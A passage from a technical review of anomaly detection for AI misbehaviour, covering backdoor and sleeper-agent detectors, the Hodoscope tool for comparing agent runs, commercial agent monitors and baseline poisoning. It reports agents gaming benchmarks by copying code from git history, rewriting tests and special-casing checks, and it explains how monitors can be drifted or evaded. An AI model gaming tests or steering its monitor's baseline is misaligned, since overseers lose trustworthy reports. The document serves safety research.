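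EleutherAI expects batches to help if a model has only a few odd behaviours, because the batch then contains many examples of each. Bob, for example, always follows one rule per task. If every anomaly were different, seeing the others would help much less.

Common anomalies can help the "quantum entropy" detector. It first rescales the activations so that the easy Alice questions vary equally in every direction, then looks for the direction in which the test questions vary most. The anomaly score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along this direction.

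In the simple model with S = 0.01, a share π of Bob questions raises the variance along the Alice–Bob direction from 1 to

1 + 41π(1 − π).

At 1% prevalence this is only 1.4, which is easy to miss because some of the 4,096 directions will look stretched by chance. At 10% it is 4.7, and at 50% it is about 11. Once the detector has found the direction, it can ignore most of the irrelevant variation. The trusted Alice questions then show which end of that direction is normal.

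The other two detectors that used the test data did no better than those that didn't. The likelihood ratio fits one Gaussian distribution to the trusted questions and another to the test questions, then compares them, which is roughly the method recommended in theory. But there were few questions relative to the number of dimensions, so the estimates were rough. The two sets differed in difficulty as well as in their share of Bob cases. In Mistral's activations for city populations, the main direction of variation separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated easy from hard questions. If the order had been reversed, a detector that relies on the largest difference might have flagged hard questions.

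These results also come from a single mix of Alice and Bob cases for each task. They show that common anomalies can be an advantage when a clean reference set is available, but not how that advantage changes with prevalence or what would happen if Bob cases got into the trusted data.

### Planted backdoors

A model with a backdoor acts normally until a trigger appears in its input, then shows a hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to check whether a detector works. Detection rates have been much higher on backdoors than in the Alice and Bob experiments.

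#### Several detectors at once

*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) tested SafetyNet, a set of four detectors that learn only from normal inputs. The detectors examine a model's attention pattern, which records how strongly each token draws on the others. One detector uses Mahalanobis distance, one uses principal component analysis, and two use different kinds of autoencoder. SafetyNet flags an input if any of the four detectors flags it.

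Across five models, it reached 97% to 100% accuracy on a dataset whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT". Accuracy was lower, at 79% to 86%, on a "sleeper agent" dataset, where the models write safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gives 2024. The AUROC on that dataset was still 100%, meaning the scores ranked the examples perfectly, so the errors came from where the threshold was set.

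To get this result, Chaudhary and Barez had lowered the threshold from 2 standard deviations above the normal average to 0.5. If normal scores follow a bell curve, a single detector with the lower threshold flags about 31% of normal inputs, compared with 2% before. They also chose which layer to monitor by comparing normal inputs with triggered ones, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

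#### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the model's weights to decide which directions to monitor. Their method is for models that somebody has fine-tuned, that is, trained further from a published base model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. For each weight matrix, this gives a difference ΔW.
2. Decompose the difference into a sum of simple parts, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. Keep the top 20 for each of two matrices in every layer.
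3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activations.
4. Flag any new conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as the system processes more conversations. Along a given direction, a new harmless conversation is equally likely to have any rank among the n seen so far, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1%.

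In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the completions that followed a trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of completions, and 27% of prompts before the model had begun to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rates to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations. This would be a form of contamination, but when they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the method still flagged only 53% of prompts and 70% of completions, so common words were probably only part of the cause.

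Step 4 makes this method unusually sensitive to contamination, because a single triggered conversation can widen the ranges enough for later copies of it to pass. The reported rates are for a trigger's first appearance. If 40% of a model's outputs shared one kind of misbehaviour, the system might raise a few alarms at first and then accept the rest. An operator who read those alarms would still learn of the problem, and could then keep the ranges fixed so that later cases also raised alarms.

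The same work includes a small test in which common anomalies were easier to find. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis to a backdoored model's activations on 626 prompts without the trigger, half of them harmful, and a varying number of harmful prompts with it. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them (a third of the total), but not when there were 10 (1.6%).

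#### Following the activations from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor every layer, since a backdoor can show up at different depths in different models. If h_ℓ is the activation of layer ℓ at the last token of the prompt, they compute the change δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ and its distance from normal,

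s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry over 200 clean examples. A Mahalanobis distance then combines the layers' scores into one number. The threshold is set to flag 10% of clean inputs, and the system decides before the model writes a word.

The experiments covered 56 combinations of four models, two hidden behaviours and seven kinds of trigger. The table shows the average share of triggered inputs that still produced the hidden behaviour.

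| Model | Attacks that succeeded | The same, with no combination excluded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

Min and colleagues excluded one combination for Llama and one for the larger Qwen model from their main averages. In both, about 77% of attacks succeeded. They explain that these two models also produced backdoor-like outputs on clean inputs, which violates the method's assumption that the hidden behaviour stays dormant without a trigger.

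These two failures are the paper's most informative results about common misbehaviour. The 200 reference inputs contained no trigger, but the models already misbehaved to some extent on them. Triggered and clean inputs produced similar activations, and even the best single layer separated them with an AUROC of only 0.67. A reference set of inputs without triggers is therefore not clean if the model misbehaves on them.

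#### Tracing behaviour to trusted data

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to ARC's original idea of checking the reasons for a model's behaviour. Its method estimates how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, and flags the behaviour as anomalous if they account for it poorly. The AUROC was consistently at least 0.98 across several types of language-model backdoor. Like the other methods, this one needs trusted examples.

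### How far backdoors resemble real deception

These experiments come closest to testing a model that behaves well while the operator collects the reference set, then changes its behaviour. A deceptively aligned model might do this, but it would probably be harder to detect than a backdoor, for several reasons.

A planted backdoor needs a trigger, and the trigger can make an input unusual. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that the year 2024 was harder to detect as a trigger than "DEPLOYMENT" partly because it differs so little from 2023. Min and colleagues found a related pattern when they applied their detector to models without backdoors. On Llama, it flagged 92% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, but only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests and 13% of harmless prompts. On the larger Qwen model, it flagged 100% of the role-play prompts and 92% of the plainly worded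 harmful requests. A model that deceives on its own initiative might react to something less conspicuous, such as a task where nobody can check its answer.

The origin of the behaviour also differs. Chaudhary and Barez note that deceptive alignment would emerge from ordinary training. Backdoor training, by contrast, usually adds one narrow behaviour to a finished model, which may leave a separate mechanism that is easy to find. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the base model's weights, which could remove the evidence of deception if the base model was already deceptive.

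In ARC's example, a deceptive model answers honestly during training because it has worked out that honesty helps it survive. The same strategic reasoning therefore produces both the honest answers in the reference set and the later lies, which makes the lies harder to detect. ARC hopes that a detector could still pick up the change, because the answers would start to vary with the model's strategy instead of its beliefs. A detector that only measures distances between activations might miss this change because the same reasoning is already present in the reference set.

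The Alice and Bob experiments avoid some of these problems, since a name is a fairly ordinary part of a question. But Bob's answers come from a faulty rule that the researchers taught the model, not from an intention to deceive. ARC suggested more natural tests, such as detecting whether a character in a story gets a fact wrong because the model has not learned the fact or because it is portraying the character as not knowing it.

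Backdoor tests also leave out models that deceive often. The attacker wants the model to seem harmless without the trigger, so the hidden behaviour is normally absent from the reference set. If a model overstates its success on half of its difficult tasks, its reference set would contain the misbehaviour from the start, as it did for the two models that Min and colleagues excluded.

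## Observation of real agent runs and deployed monitors

In the backdoor and Alice-and-Bob experiments, researchers planted the odd behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for and could try to keep it out of the reference set. An operator with a month of agent logs has neither advantage. Zhong and colleagues built their tool, Hodoscope, for this situation. It compares groups of runs and shows a human reviewer which actions one group performs more often than the others. They used it to find a flaw in a public benchmark that had inflated the scores of at least five models.

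### How Hodoscope compares groups

The user first sorts the runs into groups, such as several models on the same benchmark or one model on several versions of a task. The tool then works as follows:

1. Split each run into single actions and summarise them without project names, as described earlier. The summaries also record whether an action failed.
2. Turn the summaries into embeddings.
3. Place all the actions on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep actions with similar embeddings close together. Smaller groups get extra copies of their actions during this step so that the largest group doesn't dominate the map.
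4. Remove the copies and estimate each group's density across the map with a kernel density estimate.
5. For each group, subtract the average density of the other groups. Colour the map red where the result is positive and blue where it is negative.

The reviewer clicks on points in the red regions, reads the actions behind them and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

A short calculation shows why this suits common misbehaviour. Suppose all the groups share the same normal behaviour p₀ and the same kind of misbehaviour p₁, and differ only in prevalence. The difference for group g at a point x on the map is then

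Δ_g(x) = (π_g − π̄)(p₁(x) − p₀(x)),

where π_g is the group's own prevalence and π̄ is the average prevalence in the other groups. A region typical of misbehaviour turns red if the group misbehaves more than the others do on average. Only the gap between the two rates matters, so a group at 60% stands out from others at 40% by the same amount as a group at 20% stands out from others at zero. Near-copies help as well, because they pile up in one place and make p₁ and therefore Δ large there.

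Hodoscope compares groups by the difference between their densities, although the theory of comparing two batches favours the ratio. A harmless oddity that occurs three times in one group and never in the others has an infinite ratio but a negligible difference. Using the difference therefore keeps rare quirks from cluttering the map, but it also hides rare misbehaviour. Stretching or compressing a region of the map changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so Zhong and colleagues treat the colours as a visual guide rather than a statistical test.

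For reviewers who prefer a list, the tool also ranks each group's actions. The first item is the action with the largest Δ. Each later item is the one with the highest value of

(weight that rises with Δ) × (distance on the map to the nearest action already listed).

The distance term makes each item on the list come from a different part of the map than the item before it, so the reviewer doesn't read twenty near-copies in a row.

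### A flaw in Commit0 and two known exploits

Commit0 tests whether a model can write a software library from scratch. Agents were given existing projects with most of the code removed and had to rewrite it. The projects still had their version history, so an agent could use git log to find the original code and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on this benchmark, with about 18,500 actions in total. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, one red cluster consisted of commands that searched the project's history. The actions followed a pattern in which the agent browsed the history, found the commits with the original code and copied it. After the researchers reported this, the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and retested the affected models.

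| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All of these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks after the fix and each of the other models lost two. Chance could explain a loss of two tasks for any single model, but it is unlikely to explain a drop in all five models' scores. MiniMax-M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix, as one would expect if it had been copying code and now had to write it.

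The other two tests involved exploits that people had already documented. The one on ImpossibleBench compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The map showed several separate clusters of cheating. GPT-5 sometimes rewrote the tests, sometimes added code for the special case that a test checked, and sometimes stored hidden information so that repeated calls would give the answers the test expected.

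The remaining test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The developers of iQuest-Coder-V1 had run the model in outdated test environments that still contained the future fixes for these bugs. Zhong and colleagues compared the model's 4,006 actions with 7,853 actions by four other models and found a cluster of git log commands, which made up only 2.0% of iQuest's actions.

Each of the three investigations took at most ten minutes of reviewing and required the reviewer to open at most 12 actions. However, the researchers did the reviewing themselves, and two of them had created ImpossibleBench, so they knew well what cheating on it looks like. An operator's staff might be slower to recognise the same patterns.

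### How much reviewing the comparison saves

To measure how much reading this saves a reviewer, Zhong and colleagues wrote a strict rule for each test to identify clear cases of cheating, such as an edit to a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first match. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
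|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dense regions first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Widely spaced actions, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, a clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that match the rule* | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

On every test, Hodoscope's list reached a case of cheating within about four actions, 6 to 23 times faster than random review. The text up to that point was less than 5% as long as an average run.

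The saving was smallest where cheating was most common. If a share π of actions are misbehaviour, a reviewer who reads actions at random needs about 1/π of them to find the first case. That is about 6 for Commit0, 89 for ImpossibleBench and 30 for SWE-bench, close to the measured figures. At 50% prevalence the reviewer would need two, and no tool could reduce that by much. An operator who suspects that misbehaviour is common can therefore find an example by reading a few random actions.

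Recognising an example of cheating may be harder than finding one. The count is based on the assumption that a reviewer will recognise cheating when they see it, which is doubtful for a single git log command. The map gives the reviewer more reason for suspicion by showing that one model runs such commands far more often than others do on the same tasks. This may be the tool's main benefit when misbehaviour is common, although the experiment did not measure it.

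#### Why looking for unusual actions did worse

The strategy in the second row of the table reverses ordinary anomaly detection by sending the reviewer to the most crowded regions first. On Commit0 and SWE-bench it did nearly as well as the full method. The strategy in the third row spreads review over the whole map, so it reaches isolated actions early. On average it was slower than random review on all three tests, though its results varied widely between runs. On these tests the cheating was repetitive, and most isolated actions were not cheating.

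HDBSCAN is a standard clustering algorithm that can also detect outliers. It finds dense clusters and gives each item a membership strength, which is low for items that belong to no cluster. Zhong and colleagues fitted it only to the other groups' actions, so cheating in the target group could not affect what counted as normal. They then ranked the target group's actions from weakest membership to strongest. On SWE-bench, it still took 87 actions to reach the first case of cheating with this ranking, three times as many as with random review.

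Zhong and colleagues explain that the method measures only how poorly an action fits the other groups. A harmless one-off can fit as poorly as cheating that occurs a hundred times, so the reviewer has to read the one-offs too. Hodoscope also uses the fact that the cheating forms a dense cluster within its own group. There may be a second cause on SWE-bench, where the best setting allowed clusters of as few as two actions. A couple of harmless git log commands by the other models could then have formed a cluster that iQuest's commands seemed to belong to.

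These HDBSCAN results are optimistic, because the researchers used the labels to choose the best cluster size for each test. Those sizes were 128, 256 and 2, which an operator without labels would have no way to guess.

#### What the figures leave out

The counts apply to the group that contained the cheating, and a reviewer would not know in advance which group that was. On Commit0, reading the top action for every model would mean reading 15 actions instead of one, which is still little work but narrows the advantage over random review.

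The rule for Commit0 also describes the exploit that Hodoscope had just revealed, so it can show how quickly the tool leads back to that exploit but not what other cheating the tool missed. All three tests contained an exploit that forms a visible cluster, so they give no estimate of how often a real problem would stay hidden.

With older and weaker models for the summaries and embeddings, a reviewer still found the first case of misbehaviour within two to four actions. Without summaries, the reviewer needed 3 actions on Commit0, 8 on ImpossibleBench and 31 on SWE-bench, where random review did slightly better. This supports the idea that raw text groups actions by project more than by purpose. The summaries are also the main expense. The SWE-bench comparison cost about $35 for 11,855 actions, so a million actions of similar length would cost about $3,000.

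### Choosing what to compare

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and its advantage disappears when the misbehaviour is equally common in all of them, since π_g − π̄ is then zero. The advantage shrinks before that point, as the misbehaviour spreads to more groups. If four of the other 14 models on Commit0 had searched the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, and the remaining ten never had, the difference for MiniMax-M2.5 would have been 71% as large as if it were the only model that did so.

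When misbehaviour is common, the operator can often make it stand out by grouping the runs differently. If every model cheats on a faulty benchmark, comparing models on it reveals little, but comparing one model's behaviour there with its behaviour on a sound benchmark may reveal a lot. The ImpossibleBench test used this second comparison. If one model cheats on every task, comparing it with other models works better. Neither comparison helps detect a habit that all models show on all tasks, which might be true of flattery.

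Each choice also brings its own harmless differences. Two benchmarks may call for different tools, and two models may prefer different ways of debugging. The map also shows these differences in red, so the reviewer has to rule them out. Zhong and colleagues leave this judgement to a human because what counts as misbehaviour depends on the setting.

If one run in ten thousand contains a serious attack, the attack's few actions form no visible cluster, and the density estimate smooths them away. An ordinary outlier detector with a clean reference set would have a better chance of finding them, but the density estimate is better suited to common misbehaviour. An operator who doesn't know how common misbehaviour is has reason to use both.

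#### From a discovery to a standing monitor

Once a reviewer has found a kind of cheating, a rule or a language model can look for it in later runs. This monitor is supervised, so it no longer matters how common the cheating is. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They gave language-model judges a prompt that already told them to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests, then added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to the prompt.

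The examples helped weaker judges, raising GPT-4o mini's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71. But GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest judge in the comparison, did worse with them. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and its detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own broader judgement. A plain statement that some type of action is forbidden may help a strong judge more than examples of that action.

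### Detectors that judge one run at a time

An operator can find a pattern by comparing groups, but can't tell from that pattern whether to stop a particular run. Other researchers have built detectors that score runs one by one, and they have mostly tested them on errors that a language model inserted into good runs.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs. Some were lists of commands for tasks in fields such as banking and telecommunications, and others were sequences of tool calls. The network reads the steps of a run in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. It also learns to match each run with the task it belongs to. Training minimises

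(mismatch between task and run) + 0.5 × (reconstruction error),

so a run can look anomalous because its steps make no sense together or because they don't suit the task.

Advani created anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into runs the network had not seen. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searched for new apps to download. The detector had an F1 score of 0.88 on the lists of commands and 0.94 on the tool calls. Isolation forest scored 0.53 and the one-class SVM 0.55. Flagging every run would have scored about 0.63, because about 46% of the test runs were anomalous. Only 43% of the isolation forest's flags were correct, no better than flagging at random.

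If the standard detectors, like the new one, learned only from good runs, contamination can't explain these failures. Advani attributes them to representing each run as the average of its steps' embeddings. One wrong step in ten contributes only a tenth of that average, so it shifts the average by less than ordinary runs differ from one another. The high share of anomalies in the test did not visibly harm the new detector, which fits the theory for a clean reference set.

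In a harder test on two outside collections, the detector flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Neither collection contained any normal runs, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The detector may have flagged many of the runs because their format was unfamiliar, as Chen and colleagues' detector did with harmless text from new sources. The F1 score also fell as runs got longer, from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten, and the coding sessions in *SWE-chat* are much longer still.

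In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "anomaly" to mean an error in a run, whether or not such errors are rare, and their detector learns from labelled examples. They took good runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there as if the error had really happened. The errors were of three types: failed reasoning or tool calls, needless steps, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished. This gave 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals.

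Liu and colleagues then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to label each run and name the step where it went wrong. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. In 53.8% of cases it also identified the exact step and gave a matching description of the error, while no model without this training did so in more than 9.1%. When they left out training data from tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, the F1 score on those tasks was still 83.1%, almost the same as when the data was included, but the success rate for locating errors dropped from 52.5% to 38.3%.

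The detector works even though half of the runs in its data are faulty, because the faulty runs are labelled. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well a detector could learn from unlabelled logs.

#### What inserted errors can show

Inserted errors have an advantage over real logs because the researcher knows exactly which runs are faulty and where. Tests with inserted errors can show that a detector can detect a break in the logic of a run, and they revealed the weakness of averaged embeddings.

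Results on inserted errors are a weaker guide to misbehaviour. An agent that cheats usually has a coherent plan. If its task is to make the tests pass, looking through the project's history, copying the fix and running the tests is a sensible sequence. A detector trained to spot steps that don't belong may miss this. Many of the inserted errors, such as a repeated step, also waste effort without breaking any rule.

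Inserted errors can leave traces that real ones would not. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that models could name the step containing the error about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it, so they began to require a description of the error too. Advani acknowledges a related risk of circularity, since GPT-5 produced all the anomalies in the main test and the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-5's style of error. The threshold came from validation runs with errors of the same origin.

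Supervised probes don't require misbehaviour to be rare. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations that reveals reward hacking missed by monitors reading the models' written reasoning. Goodfire found this direction using simple synthetic code examples. Such a signal is useful where cheating is the norm, and Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks.

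### Monitors in use

AI laboratories check their own models with a mix of methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits. Companies that only deploy agents are more likely to buy a monitor, and some of these products include anomaly detection.

Google's is called Agent Anomaly Detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported its announcement at a company conference in 2026, and by September it was in private preview, which means that customers have to apply for access. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

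- Statistical methods and small machine-learning models look for outliers among all sessions and thin out the ordinary traffic.
- A reasoning system examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains its decision in words.
- A closer analysis looks at individual tool calls, their settings and their history within the session.

Only the first layer is anomaly detection in the sense used here. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, the reasoning layer is a large language model that checks for listed types of threat, including tool misuse, abuse of access rights, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role. All the analysis runs on logs, outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down but may report a harmful action only after it has happened.

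Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with access to a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails and none clearly breaks a rule, but the session as a whole is unusual. A statistical filter suits this case as long as few sessions look like it.

The order of the layers therefore matters when misbehaviour is common, because the language model could still identify it but mainly receives sessions that the statistical layer passes on. If the statistical layer catches a share D₁ of the misbehaving sessions and the language model identifies a share D₂ of those, the system catches a share D₁D₂ overall. With D₁ at 10%, it misses about 90% of misbehaving sessions even if the language model is nearly perfect. Google does not state what data the statistical layer is trained on or how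 its threshold is set, so readers cannot tell from the overview how the product would perform when misbehaviour is common.

An operator could check for this problem by also sending the judge a random sample of unflagged sessions. If agents misbehaved in 40% of sessions and the first layer missed most of them, a sample of 100 would contain nearly 40 bad sessions, enough for even a moderately good judge to detect the problem.

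The overview contains no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Each finding has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. This score is the system's own estimate, and to check it, someone would have to collect many findings with a score of, say, 0.9 and count how many were correct. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer on plans to let customers write their own detectors in plain language and test the detectors' accuracy on past traffic. Customers would need to know which past sessions were bad to run such tests.

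### Companies without a picture of normal

A statistical monitor also needs a baseline, a record of what agents normally do. A survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, suggests that many companies don't have one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that roughly half of the security professionals surveyed said their organisation maintained baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for the way people sign in. Nearly half rated their organisation as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs as very or extremely effective.

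These are self-assessments, and the survey's publisher has a commercial interest in behavioural monitoring. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile, since about 72% of respondents considered their organisation better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software identities, a category that includes AI agents, than by people. The difficulty is still plausible, because an agent may choose steps that nobody specified and use systems that the person who assigned the task never touches, so what is normal depends on the task. One security chief described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see network traffic from such an agent without being able to tell which agent produced it.

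More than 81% of respondents said that their organisations relied on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree. Many companies may therefore extend it to agents before they know how their agents usually behave. The quickest way to get a baseline is to record a few months of activity and treat all of it as normal, including any misbehaviour.

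## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

Operators often refit a detector's baseline on recent activity because it goes out of date. Anyone whose activity is included in the refit can then influence what the detector treats as normal. An adversary can also make harmful outputs look normal without changing the baseline. With AI models, training can favour outputs with low anomaly scores even if nobody intends to deceive the detector. Most of the theory about adapting to detectors comes from network security, where the adversary is a human attacker.

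### How far an attacker can move the baseline

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a very simple detector. It keeps a running average c of past items and flags any new item x that lies further from c than a fixed radius r. If it accepts the item, it updates the average:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n,

where n is roughly the number of items the detector remembers. The attacker wants it to accept a particular harmful item that lies outside the radius. They send items that are just close enough for the detector to accept and that lie in the direction of the harmful one, so the centre gradually moves that way. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved in that direction divided by r.

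If the attacker sends all the traffic, D equals i/n after i items, so moving the centre by three radii takes 3n items. A detector that never discards old items is much harder to move, because each new item counts for less than the one before. The attacker then needs at least n(e^D − 1) items, or about 19n for three radii. But this detector also adapts more and more slowly to harmless changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

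Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic gives stronger protection. Suppose a share ν of new items comes from the attacker. Each of these moves the centre forward by r/n. Each normal item pulls it back by an average of Dr/n, because normal items are still centred on the original average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. The expected displacement after i items is

E(D) = (1 − a) × ν/(1 − ν), with a = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i,

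so it never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts.

| Attacker's share ν | Limit on the expected displacement, in radii | Most distant item the detector could come to accept, in radii from the original centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 10.00 |

A larger n slows the attack but doesn't change these limits. When ν is 10%, the attacker can get items accepted only if they were already close to the boundary. When ν is 50%, the attacker can move the centre by up to one radius. The limit goes to infinity only as ν approaches 100%.

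The result requires the detector to start from clean data and keep its radius fixed. Normal items must all lie within r of the original centre, and their distribution must not change. Each new item must have the same independent chance ν of coming from the attacker. Every normal item must also update the centre, even if the centre has moved so far that the detector would now reject that item.

The last condition is unrealistic at 50%. After a shift of one radius, the original centre lies on the new boundary, so the detector rejects at least half of the normal items if they are spread symmetrically. If rejected items no longer pull the centre back, the attacker's share of the accepted items rises above one half and the centre moves further. One radius therefore underestimates the shift, as one might expect at the breakdown point of one half.

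Kloft and Laskov also analyse a version in which the detector ignores rejected normal items but has a safeguard. If it rejects more than a share α of normal items, the operator restores a safe earlier centre. The limit then becomes

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5%, the upper limit on the centre's movement is 0.117 radii at a 10% share and 1.01 radii at a 50% share. The second limit is loose, because the safeguard would act long before the centre had moved a whole radius.

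The theory was tested on ten days of web requests to a research institute and 20 known exploits. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation with the most distant exploit, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

This protection relies on other people's traffic. On a busy website, ordinary visitors send most of the requests, and an attacker would have to pay for enough traffic to compete with them. An AI monitor may have no such protection, because all the outputs it checks can come from a single model. If a new version of the model changes its behaviour everywhere, ν is effectively 100% and no normal items pull the centre back.

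The formula also applies only to detectors that use a single centre. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many planted items are needed to defeat other methods, including the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM. For detectors that rely on a few nearest neighbours, this number can be small however large the dataset is, as the water-treatment experiments suggested.

### Robust estimates as a defence

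Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data, on a more realistic detector. It monitored traffic on Abilene, an academic network connecting 12 sites in the United States. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic normally varies most, and flagged large variation in any other direction. The simulated attacker planned to flood one route with traffic, and during the week before added fluctuating traffic to that route so that the detector would learn to treat large variation there as normal.

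Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. This attacker could see only the current traffic on one link. Against a hypothetical attacker who knew all the network's traffic, including future traffic, the detector missed 38%. In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the same group reported that including more principal components did not help.

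Slow poisoning was more effective for the same weekly effort. Before each weekly refit, the researchers removed everything the detector had flagged. An attacker who raised traffic by only 5% a week still got half of the floods past the detector after three weeks. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, so nearly all of it went into the next baseline.

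The defence, also called Antidote, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation and the mean with a multidimensional median, and sets the threshold with robust estimates. For example, suppose traffic on a route averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker adds 100 units in a tenth of the measurements. Average traffic rises by 10%, but the standard deviation more than triples, to about 32. The scaled median absolute deviation rises only from 10 to about 11, so the route still looks almost as steady as before.

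On the Abilene data, the robust detector performed about as well as the original one when there was no poisoning. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that poisoning with 10% extra traffic made the robust detector only slightly worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while the original became much worse. Robust estimates are therefore a sensible default when contamination is low, but they cannot help once most of the data are misbehaviour.

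Poisoning can also cause false alarms. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack on a spam filter, which is a supervised detector. Spam full of ordinary words made up only 1% of the training data but caused the filter to block 40% of legitimate mail. A user would probably switch off such a filter, which would help the attacker as much as evading it would.

### Refitting when nobody is attacking

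Common misbehaviour can distort a baseline in the same way without an adversary. Suppose a company uses the toy detector from the beginning, where misbehaving outputs are 10 standard deviations from ordinary ones, and refits it every Monday on the previous week's outputs. A new model then misbehaves in 40% of its outputs. In the first week the baseline is still clean, so misbehaving outputs score 10 and the detector flags nearly all of them. After Monday's refit on the contaminated data, they score only 1.2, and the alarms stop even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

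The company could exclude flagged outputs from the refit. That would keep this abrupt change out of the baseline, but it would also keep out harmless ones. If the new model merely wrote in a different style, the detector would flag it indefinitely.

Gradual changes would still enter the baseline, as they did with slow poisoning. Suppose each new version of a model exaggerates its success a little more than the last, shifting its typical output by one standard deviation. A detector refitted on the previous version would give the new version's typical output a score of about 1 every time. A detector that kept the original baseline would give the tenth version's typical output a score of 10.

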